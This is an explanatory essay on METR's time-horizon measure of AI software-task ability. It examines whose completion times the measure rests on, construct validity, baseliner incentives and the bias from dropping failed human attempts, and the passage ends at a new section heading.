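# Human completion times as a baseline for AI replacing software engineering work

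## Timing people in order to measure AI

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in terms of human working time. Evaluators hire people to do software tasks and time them, then give the same tasks to the AI system. From the results, they work out the task length, in human time, at which the system fails about half of its attempts. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and calls this length the 50% time horizon.

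An AI system that can finish tasks that take a person a week may not be able to replace a week of somebody's paid work, though readers often take the figures as quantities of labour. Whether it can depends on whom the evaluators timed, what those people knew when they started, and how closely the tasks resemble what software engineers do at work.

### Why use a duration at all

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of problems, and the score is the percentage solved. This score can rank two models on those problems, but it gives little idea of how far apart they are, since a rise from 40% to 60% may be a small step or a very large one depending on which extra problems were solved. Percentages also can't separate models at either end of the scale. Two models that solve everything tie at 100%, and as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a really bad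 model and an extremely bad one both score 0%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They complain that models now reach top scores on each new benchmark faster than on the last. Benchmark designers also tend to pick problems because current models fail them, which skews comparisons with people. It is hard to find one test that gives useful scores to both GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a 2025 model.

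Measuring tasks by how long they take people makes AI progress easier to understand, because most people have a feel for the difference between a one-minute job and a one-day job. The scale also has no built-in maximum, so evaluators can add longer tasks as models improve. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, considers it the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The drawback is that the measurement depends on who is timed, since a task that takes one person an hour may take someone else more or less time.

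Kwa and colleagues credit the idea to the researcher Richard Ngo. In 2023 Ngo proposed grading AI systems by time instead of treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do them. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in a picture or spot an ungrammatical sentence. A one-hour AGI would have to handle most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would have to write something the size of an operating system. Ngo thought it important to compare AI with experts, because laypeople have little practice at most things, but doubted that the exact standard of expertise would matter much.

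METR narrowed this considerably to make it measurable. It uses software tasks instead of "most cognitive tasks," and it doesn't require AI systems to outperform experts. It times people on a task, gives an AI system the same task, and records whether the system succeeds.

### The tasks

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), supplied 97, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine learning research engineering, each eight hours long. The remaining 66 were "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps of a developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these to place models from before 2023 on the same scale as later ones.

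Kwa and colleagues give an example at each scale:

| Task length | What the task involves |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files |
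| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, without losing any of its functions |

Longer tasks differ in kind from shorter ones. Tasks that take less than a minute mostly test knowledge. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package. Kwa and colleagues judge that the shortest tasks that could have economic value on their own take about an hour.

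A program scores every task, and METR converts each score to a pass or a fail. On HCAST, the pass mark is the target that baseliners (people hired to attempt the tasks under timed conditions) also have to reach. On RE-Bench, people can keep improving their solutions for as long as they have time, so METR sets the pass mark at the average score of human runs lasting seven to nine hours. The eight-hour figure for RE-Bench tasks is therefore a time budget rather than a finishing time.

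METR also restricts what it counts as one long task. It treats solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide the work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its current figures, gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

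### From times to a horizon

METR assigns each task a single length. For most tasks, this is the geometric mean of the successful human times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

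The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the system completes a given task, and t is the task length. METR fits h and β separately for each system, where h is the system's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is natural, though another base would only rescale β. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and zero into one half. When a task is as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero, so p is 50% whatever the value of β.

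Suppose an imaginary system has h = 120 minutes and β = 1. For a 30-minute task, log 120 − log 30 = log 4, or about 1.39, so the probability of success is σ(1.39), or 0.80. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, the difference is −1.39 and the probability drops to 0.20. A second system with the same h but β = 0.5 would have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 on these tasks. Both systems have a two-hour horizon, but the first is clearly the better choice for half-hour tasks.

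A model can't be relied on to complete every task shorter than its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. For a model with a two-hour 50% horizon, that means tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. If the imaginary system with β = 1 had to succeed 99% of the time, it would be limited to tasks of little more than a minute, according to the formula. METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

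A model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the 2025 paper but completed some tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, incorrectly introduces the horizon as the longest task a model can do, then describes the curve correctly. Success is also uneven near the horizon. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't show how long the AI works.

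The formula also assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten makes it harder by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Durations are easier to understand than percentages, but their steps are also uneven. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, for example, is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

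### Where the measure stands in late 2026

METR measures the rate of progress by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope gives the calendar time in which the best models' horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues estimated GPT-2's horizon at two seconds and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because a batch of tasks that is easy for AI raises every model's horizon and has little effect on the trend.

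Seven months is now a historical figure. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes. It has 228 tasks, and 31 of them have lengths of eight hours or more, up from 14. On this suite the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. (Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR carried over its old estimates for the earliest models.)

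The new tasks also changed the estimates for models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may be due to the change of tasks.

Models soon became too capable for this suite as well. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were therefore needed. When a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so the estimate becomes very imprecise. Cotra gives the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version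 of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR published its answer, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original chart's doubling time as four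 months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven. Four months is closer to the Time Horizon 1.1 result for models released since 2023.

The one-week figure applies to work with a checkable answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A week for whom?

Faisal's headline, with its "week's worth of human work", is a fair example of how the public hears about the measure. Someone who manages engineers will naturally picture the engineers they already employ, and METR's wording allows that reading. Its definition refers to the time a "human expert" takes, and the abstract of the 2025 paper describes future AI automating software tasks "that currently take humans a month".

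METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor, with little or no prior knowledge of the project, could complete in two hours. An experienced employee who already knows the project would probably need less time, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of such a person's daily work. The difference may be large. In one small METR test, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers to fix the same issues.

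## What a human completion time is meant to stand for

A software task has no single human completion time, because people who know the code can be much faster than contractors. Evaluators have to choose one, and the right choice depends on what they want it to measure. Psychologists have worked on this kind of problem since the 1950s, because they can't directly observe most of what they test for, such as intelligence and anxiety. They want a test to have construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what people interpret it as measuring.

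### Construct validity

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the reasoning behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

Some tests can be justified with little of this reasoning. An employer might ask job applicants to take a test that involves moving blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but the test is useful if people with high scores turn out to be better workers. A psychologist who believes that a questionnaire measures anxiety has no such outcome to compare the scores with, so the psychologist works out what else should be true of anxious people and checks whether it is true of high scorers. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, high scorers sweat more when they hear that they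 have failed an exam, and students who know them rate them as tense. Their scores have almost nothing to do with social class or career plans, so the questionnaire probably isn't measuring academic ambition instead.

Another of their examples, hunger, is closer to task times. A researcher can record exactly how long an animal has gone without food. But if the researcher thinks of hunger as the body's need for food, the hours are only a rough guide, because they don't reflect how much energy the animal has used. A programmer's completion time can also be exact and still be a poor guide to how much work a task involves, because it doesn't reflect what the programmer already knew.

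Whether human completion times are good enough depends on the conclusion someone draws from them. Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive, in one sense, to ask whether a test is valid, because "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a measurement can go wrong. It can leave out part of what it should cover, or it can be affected by something irrelevant. If the questions in a subject exam are hard to read, poor readers get low marks even when they know the subject. A musician who has already practised the piece in a sight-reading test gets too high a score. But people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. When an exam selects people for a job that involves a lot of reading, questions that are hard to read may be a fair part of it.

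The same disagreement arises over whether a completion time should reflect a maintainer's knowledge of the code. An evaluator comparing programmers' ability would exclude that knowledge because it resembles prior practice at the task, but an employer who wants to know what a repair costs would include it.

Almost any fact about a test could bear on its validity, so it is hard to know which evidence to collect first. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) warned that testers tend to collect whatever is easiest to get, even if it leaves the main doubts unresolved. The remedy is to write out every step from the score to the conclusion, including the assumptions, and then look for evidence on the most doubtful ones. Kane calls these steps the interpretive argument and the case for believing them the validity argument.

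### The same problem in AI benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to AI in *Measuring what Matters*. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They describe a benchmark as a chain of steps in which researchers pick a phenomenon, choose tasks that should reveal it, score the answers with some metric, and make a claim about the phenomenon. For GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

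Of the papers, 78% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

METR does better than most of these benchmarks. It publishes confidence intervals, times people on the same tasks, and has tried its method on several more realistic sets of tasks. But it aims to measure the ability of AI to complete software tasks, and a reader who converts the result into hours of engineering work is making a claim about something different, even though the tasks and metric are the same. This seems to be a common problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites evidence that evaluations of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims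 people make from them.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. The paper separates criteria, which can be measured directly, from constructs, which are abstract. An AI system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, an ability that counts as a criterion. Concluding that the system has human-level mathematical reasoning, a construct, takes far more evidence. A measurement that fails to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one.

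If a system has a two-hour horizon, it is a modest claim that it would complete about half of any new two-hour tasks METR wrote in the same style. To claim that it would complete half of the two-hour jobs at a particular company, someone would have to show that METR's results predict success there. The claim that the system has the abilities of a software engineer goes further still, since people don't agree on what those abilities are.

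Labour substitution means AI doing work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, at acceptable quality and total cost. A company could measure it fairly directly by comparing the paid hours that similar projects take with and without AI, so in Salaudeen and colleagues' terms it is closer to a criterion than a construct. The time horizon could at best predict labour substitution, as the block test predicts job performance, and would need the same kind of check.

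### Four meanings of one duration

People may take a task's duration to mean the time needed by a capable outsider, an experienced employee working on their own code, or an average professional in the labour market. They may also take it to mean how hard the task is for an AI system. A hypothetical bug shows how much these four meanings can differ.

An online shop charges some customers twice on the autumn night when the clocks go back, because its payment program runs at 1:30 a.m. and that time occurs twice. The simplest fix is to have the program use a time standard that ignores clock changes.

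A good contractor who has never seen the shop's code takes three hours to fix a fault in the refund program: an hour to get the program running, an hour and a half to find the cause, and half an hour to repair it. An employee who fixed the same fault last year recognises it from the first complaint and finishes in 20 minutes. A less skilled, average professional might need five hours as a new arrival but only one after a year at the shop. Most professionals work on code they know, so an average completion time for the labour market means little until someone specifies how well the people being averaged know the code.

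Difficulty for an AI system is measured by its success rate, not by time. Clock-change bugs are common and programmers often discuss them online, so a system might fix this one nine times out of ten. If it has the same success rate on tasks that take contractors ten minutes, the bug is as hard for that system as a ten-minute task.

| What the duration is taken to mean | Result for the invented bug |
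|---|---|
| A capable outsider's time | 3 hours |
| An experienced employee's time on their own code | 20 minutes |
| An average professional's time | 5 hours when new to the code, 1 hour after a year |
| Difficulty for an AI system | Equal to a typical 10-minute task |

The same bug would be much harder for AI if the shop's bank needed reports in local time, under an agreement that nobody wrote down. The employee would remember the agreement and still finish in 20 minutes. The contractor and the AI system would both probably choose the simplest repair, which would stop the double charges but break the bank's reports.

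How much labour an AI system saves depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If the system correctly fixes ten bugs like the original one, it saves 30 hours of a contractor's time or 3 hours and 20 minutes of the employee's. A company that already has the employee saves only the smaller amount.

METR's definition is closest to the capable outsider. Kwa and colleagues aim to estimate the time of a "domain knowledgeable human (without task-specific context)", though their looser phrases, such as "human professionals", sound more like the average professional. They also compare their results with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects with estimated completion times. The instruction for those estimates was to assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Kwa and colleagues quote this instruction, but they also describe the estimates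 as meant to represent how long high-context maintainers would take, and maintainers know the code much better than an engineer does after a few hours.

More data would not settle which meaning is right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a good estimate of an ability. This works when their faults differ and cancel out. Timing another thousand contractors would give a very precise estimate of how long contractors take, but it would not show how long the employee would take.

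### Skill, familiarity and context

The people in the example differ in skill, familiarity and context. Skill is general ability at software work, which carries over between projects. Familiarity is practice with the tools and kind of problem a task involves, gained on any project. Context is knowledge that the task description leaves out about a particular codebase, its history and its organisation's priorities.

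METR uses "context" in much the same way, but often applies it to tasks instead of people. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa describes low-context tasks as isolated ones that need no prior knowledge of a codebase. The definition here also covers history and priorities, because the agreement with the bank isn't in the code.

A job change shows how skill, familiarity and context differ. A programmer who moves to another company but does the same kind of work in the same language keeps their skill and familiarity but loses their context. If the new job also involves an unfamiliar language and a new kind of problem, they keep only their skill.

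Suppose the shop hires a brilliant programmer who has spent years on payment systems elsewhere. On the first morning, the programmer has skill and familiarity but no context. They may find the cause of the double charges in half an hour and then disrupt the bank's reports. Skill helps people gain context, since good programmers can learn an unfamiliar codebase quickly, but it won't reveal an agreement that only a colleague remembers.

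The employee who needed 20 minutes may still be a mediocre programmer. If the shop wanted a new payment program, the contractor might write it in half the time the employee would need. An evaluator who timed everyone only on the double-charging bug would wrongly conclude that the employee was the most skilled.

Familiarity needs its own name because an engineer can know a system well but not the language it is written in. For example, the engineer who designed the payment system might move to another team for two years while colleagues rewrite the program in a language this engineer has never used. The engineer still knows about the bank and can guess the cause of the bug, but has to look up how to write almost every line. A month of practice in the language would make the engineer much faster without teaching them anything about the shop.

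Whether knowledge counts as familiarity or context depends on the task. Many programs use the same few libraries (ready-made packages of code) to handle dates. Knowing one of these libraries well counts as familiarity if the task is to repair the shop's program, but as context if the task is to repair the library itself. An AI model may have learned a public codebase during training, which would give it context that a contractor lacks. However, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors and maintainers on METR's internal code, which the models had not seen.

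METR's baseliners are skilled and usually familiar with the kind of problem, but they have no context. Kwa says in the METR post that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than them.

### From a timed attempt to an hour of labour

Kwa's post also describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI systems can replace with a 50% success rate. ("Serial" means work that one person does step by step.) Yet the same post warns that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours to AI. The two statements are compatible if "replace" refers only to what happens on the benchmark. Getting from the benchmark to a workplace takes a longer argument, which Kane's method would set out like this:

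1. The recorded times accurately show how long baseliners need.
2. The professionals who would otherwise do the work need about as long as the baseliners.
3. Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems.
4. The tasks resemble real software work.
5. When an AI system succeeds at a task, nobody has to spend the hours that a person would have needed for it.

If all of these premises are true, a system with an eight-hour horizon can replace about half of the eight-hour pieces of work that professionals do. Each premise could be false, and different evidence would disprove each one.

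Timing the same tasks again could show that the recorded times are inaccurate. If a second group of similar baseliners took three times as long, the task lengths would be unreliable even as a record of how long baseliners take. METR's task lengths also leave out failed attempts, and Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the lengths are expert estimates.

An evaluator could test whether professionals need as long as baseliners by giving the tasks to people who normally do that work. If they were consistently five times faster, the premise would be false, but anyone who knew the gap could correct for it. No simple correction would work if the gap varied unpredictably between tasks, and the range of five to 18 times in METR's test suggests that it may.

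Human completion time is a guide to how difficult a task is for AI only if systems succeed less often on eight-hour tasks than on ten-minute ones. On METR's software tasks, success does fall as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success when it tried the same approach on video-understanding tasks.

Suppose someone drew tasks at random from companies and timed people on them as METR does. If AI systems succeeded on these tasks much less often than their horizons predict, the premise that METR's tasks resemble real work would fail. There is some reason to expect this, since Kwa and colleagues note that real tasks rarely have automatic scoring and often involve other people, limited resources and conditions that change during the work. In Messick's terms, METR's suite may leave out part of what it should cover.

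An AI system may also succeed at a task without saving the hours. Someone has to write the instructions, check the result and repair any mistakes. If the shop's employee needs 20 minutes to check an AI system's fix for the double charges, the shop has saved nothing, even though the system completed a three-hour task by METR's standard. The shop also saves nothing if it would never have paid a person to do the work. Kwa's post adds that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly or hard to spot.

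Nguyen and Fithian have their own checklist for time horizons. It covers whether the tasks are representative, whether one ability score per system and one difficulty score per task describe the results well, whether human time has the same clear meaning for every task, whether human time predicts AI success, and whether equal gains in the horizon mean equal gains in ability. They analyse only the last two and assume that the others hold. At least the assumption about the meaning of human time is doubtful, since the eight hours assigned to RE-Bench tasks is a time budget, while most other lengths are finishing times. The checklist also leaves out whether success saves anyone's time, because they are interested in whether the horizon measures capability, so a time horizon could pass all five checks and still be a poor measure of labour.

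Evidence from workplaces can test the whole argument at once, but a bad result is hard to interpret. Suppose a company gives its engineers a system with a one-week horizon and finds that projects take as many paid hours as before. As Cronbach and Meehl point out, when a prediction fails, any step in the argument behind it may be wrong. The company's own engineers may be much faster than the baseliners, its projects may be messier than the benchmark, or checking the system's work may take up the time saved. The company would need to test these explanations separately.

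### Tracking progress and counting hours

Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015) that psychologists have used the word "validity" both for whether a score means what its makers intend and for whether it is suitable for a particular use. Messick puts both under construct validity. On both views, each use of a score needs its own support. The time horizon has at least two uses, since researchers use it to track how fast AI is improving and readers use it to count the hours of work that AI can replace.

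Human completion times can be accurate enough to measure how fast AI is improving but too inaccurate to estimate how much work it could take over. Suppose three successive AI systems have horizons of one, two and four hours based on contractors' completion times, and employees are always nine times faster than contractors. Based on employees' times, the horizons are about seven, 13 and 27 minutes. The horizon doubles from each system to the next on both scales, so a researcher would find the same doubling time with either. But a manager estimating how much of an employee's work the latest system could take over would get a very different answer from a horizon of four hours than from one of 27 minutes.

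METR mostly had the first use in mind. Kwa's priority was the long-run trend and when it reaches a month of work. According to the METR post, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to the trend.

Evaluators can even track progress without a unit of time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each AI system from the tasks it completed, treating each task's difficulty as a separate quantity that human time only partly predicts. They then rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, and the results almost matched METR's figures (R² = 0.996 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect fit). The shape of the trend therefore doesn't depend on reading the scores as minutes and hours. But to say that a score equals four hours of work, an evaluator needs human times and has to decide which people's times to use.

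Errors that change with task length make it harder to track AI progress accurately. If evaluators estimated human completion times correctly for short tasks but too high for long ones, newer models would seem to improve faster than they had. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

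## Who is hired, how they are paid and timed, and which attempts count

METR bases most task lengths on the times of only a few people, so the result depends on who they are, what they earn for finishing, and how METR treats failed attempts. The final figure does not include these details. A four-hour task length may come from several successful attempts, a single one, or only a researcher's estimate.

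### The baseliners

Outside contractors from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that these contractors average about five years of relevant experience, that the software engineers have somewhat more than the others, and that most of the contractors attended a university in the world's top 100. METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks, which take only seconds.

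Kwa and colleagues think the people timed on these tasks are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, and METR's results page describes a task's length as the time a "human expert" needs. The tasks are less demanding than that phrase suggests, since METR expects that someone with a few years of experience in the right field could do most of HCAST.

The baseliners are skilled, but their familiarity varies from task to task. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to do port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another). Others failed because they didn't know enough about the subject.

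The people METR timed are also not a fair sample of the profession, because most of them graduated from leading universities. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. To support a claim about knowledge workers in general, or even about software engineers, METR would have to time a representative group of them.

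METR says that a time horizon is always relative to the baseliners' skill and context, and that these push the times in opposite directions. Unusually skilled baseliners finish sooner than an average engineer would, which makes the task lengths shorter, but baseliners who don't know the project take longer than an employee would, which makes them longer. The two errors do not necessarily cancel out. METR designed the HCAST tasks to need little context, so outsiders lose less time on them than on a company's own code, and skill may well have the larger effect on HCAST times.

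Each task also has few human attempts, typically about four in the suite of 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If half of them fail, the task's estimated length depends on the two people who succeeded. If those two take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, twice what it would be if both had taken two hours.

Recorded task lengths also depend on which people attempt which tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. Suppose strong baseliners work twice as fast as weak ones, and a weak baseliner does a short task in one hour while a strong one does a long task in eight. The weak baseliner would have needed 16 hours for the long task, so it takes any one person 16 times as long as the short task, but the recorded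 lengths differ only by a factor of eight. An AI system whose horizon moved from the first task to the second would seem to have doubled its horizon three times instead of four, and METR's chart would understate the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened and has asked METR for the data.

### What happens during an attempt

Baseliners do HCAST tasks on Vivaria, the same open-source platform that METR used to run the AI agents. They get the same instructions as the agents, usually between a sentence or two and a few paragraphs long, and the same starting files, which may contain code, data or documentation. The same program scores the human and AI solutions to a task against the same target. METR records the baseliner's screen and audio and checks the recordings for cheating. Baseliners may not use AI tools on HCAST, and METR discards any attempt in which it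 finds them.

With a shared setup, neither the person nor the AI gets a hint that the other lacks, but the person's recorded time still includes reading as well as work. In recordings of tasks that took five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. A ten-minute task might therefore contain anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of work. This could be one reason why, in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from two to 30 minutes, because the recorded time for the shorter tasks in that range may depend more on the length of the instructions than on the problem.

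Starting and stopping an attempt on the usual platform adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which would have ruined the measurement for SWAA, where some tasks take less than two seconds. METR built a separate web application whose timer starts after the general instructions and stops as soon as the person answers. People get one try at each multiple-choice question, which prevents random guessing. They can retry other questions until they answer correctly or skip. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each of the rest. It began with 71 tasks and removed five that more than one person had failed, so SWAA contains only tasks that nearly everyone can do.

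RE-Bench contractors come from the same pool, but they have a fixed eight hours and may use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues note that the tools may have raised the human scores, and therefore the score an AI system needs to pass.

The choice of AI tool can substantially change how long people take to complete a task. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. One of the RE-Bench tasks is much the same. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

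If METR allowed current AI tools on HCAST, task lengths would shrink with every new generation of tools, and an old model's horizon would fall even though the model had not changed. Barring the tools keeps the scale steady for tracking progress over several years. An employer whose engineers already work with AI needs the shorter, assisted times instead, because those are the hours it pays for.

### What the pay encourages

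METR pays HCAST baseliners bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other baseliners. These incentives are sensible for someone who expects to finish, but they give someone who is stuck a reason to stop. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early, and to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

For example, suppose that every completed task pays a $100 bonus, and a baseliner who is stuck thinks four more hours would give a 20% chance of success. Those hours are worth $20 in expected bonus, or $5 an hour. A new task that takes two hours and has an 80% chance of success is worth $80, or $40 an hour, so the baseliner should switch. An employee with the same bug usually can't switch, because somebody has to fix it.

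A baseliner giving up is therefore weak evidence that the task was beyond them. The incentive also affects the times of those who succeed. If people quit whenever progress is slow, those who finish will mostly be people who found the task easy, perhaps because they had solved a similar one before. Their average time will be shorter than the average for everyone who could have finished.

METR also paid for no more than eight hours on a task, but the longest HCAST tasks have lengths of up to 30 hours. Probably few of those lengths came from ordinary timed attempts.

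### Dropping the attempts that fail

Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded. Their appendix gives a total of about 460 for HCAST alone, with the same 286 successes, so the success rate was either 51% or 62% depending on which total is the right one to use. On SWAA, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. All of these attempts together took 2,529 hours. (They are attempts and not people, since a contractor could do many tasks.)

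METR computes task lengths from successful attempts only, so on many of the longer tasks, more than half of the attempts are not used.

Kwa and colleagues excluded failed attempts for two reasons. To use the failures properly, they would have had to estimate, for each task, how the chance of success rises with the time a person spends on it, and that would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI systems. A contractor may fail because they lack the right expertise, get bored or have to answer the door, which is weak evidence of how hard the task would be for a model.

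The principled reason for METR to leave out people who gave up is less clear-cut than it sounds, because AI systems also give up and METR counts those attempts against them. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed attempts by OpenAI's o1 model and found that it had abandoned the task too early in half of them.

Dropping failures makes task lengths too short, especially when success depends partly on luck. For example, a fault might have five equally likely causes, each of which takes an hour to investigate. If everyone quits after one wrong guess, one person in five finds the cause within the hour, and METR would give the task a length of one hour. Someone who kept going until they found the cause would need three hours on average. An AI system that investigates one cause and stops would succeed in a fifth of its attempts and seem bad at one-hour tasks, even though it did as well as the people.

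Kwa and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates AI performance for this reason. The problem is worst on long tasks, because so many attempts at them fail. If the length estimates for those tasks are the least accurate, METR may also have underestimated how fast AI systems are improving.

Evaluators can use survival analysis to include failed attempts instead of discarding them. In medical studies, for example, some patients are still alive when the study ends. Researchers don't know how long those patients will live, but survival analysis lets them use the fact that the patients survived at least until then. Similarly, if a baseliner gives up after six hours, the evaluator knows that this person needed more than six hours.

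Suppose three people attempt a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four and a half, and the third gives up after six. METR would drop the third attempt and take the geometric mean of the other two, which is three hours. Counting the third attempt as finished at six hours would raise the geometric mean to 3.8 hours, which is still too low because that person had not finished.

Kwa and colleagues say that completion times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Survival analysis looks for the version of this curve that makes the three results most probable together. It maximises

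L = f(2) × f(4.5) × (1 − F(6))

where f(t) is how densely the curve packs completion times around t hours, and F(t) is the fraction of people who finish within t hours. The last factor is the probability that someone is still working after six hours. The best-fitting curve has its midpoint at about 4.3 hours, nearly half as long again as METR's figure.

If the third person had instead given up after ten minutes to look for a better-paid task, the attempt would add almost no information, because hardly anyone could have finished by then, and the estimate would stay at three hours. METR's rule treats both quitters alike, whereas survival analysis gives much more weight to the attempt that lasted most of a day than to the one abandoned after ten minutes.

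The method can't fully correct the data because it assumes that everyone would finish eventually, which is false of a person who lacks the necessary knowledge. It also assumes that people who quit at six hours would have needed about as much additional time as people still working at that point. Those who quit are probably further from the end, in which case 4.3 hours is still an underestimate. Any estimate from three attempts is also shaky. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account across METR's data, AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed little.

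### A time horizon for people

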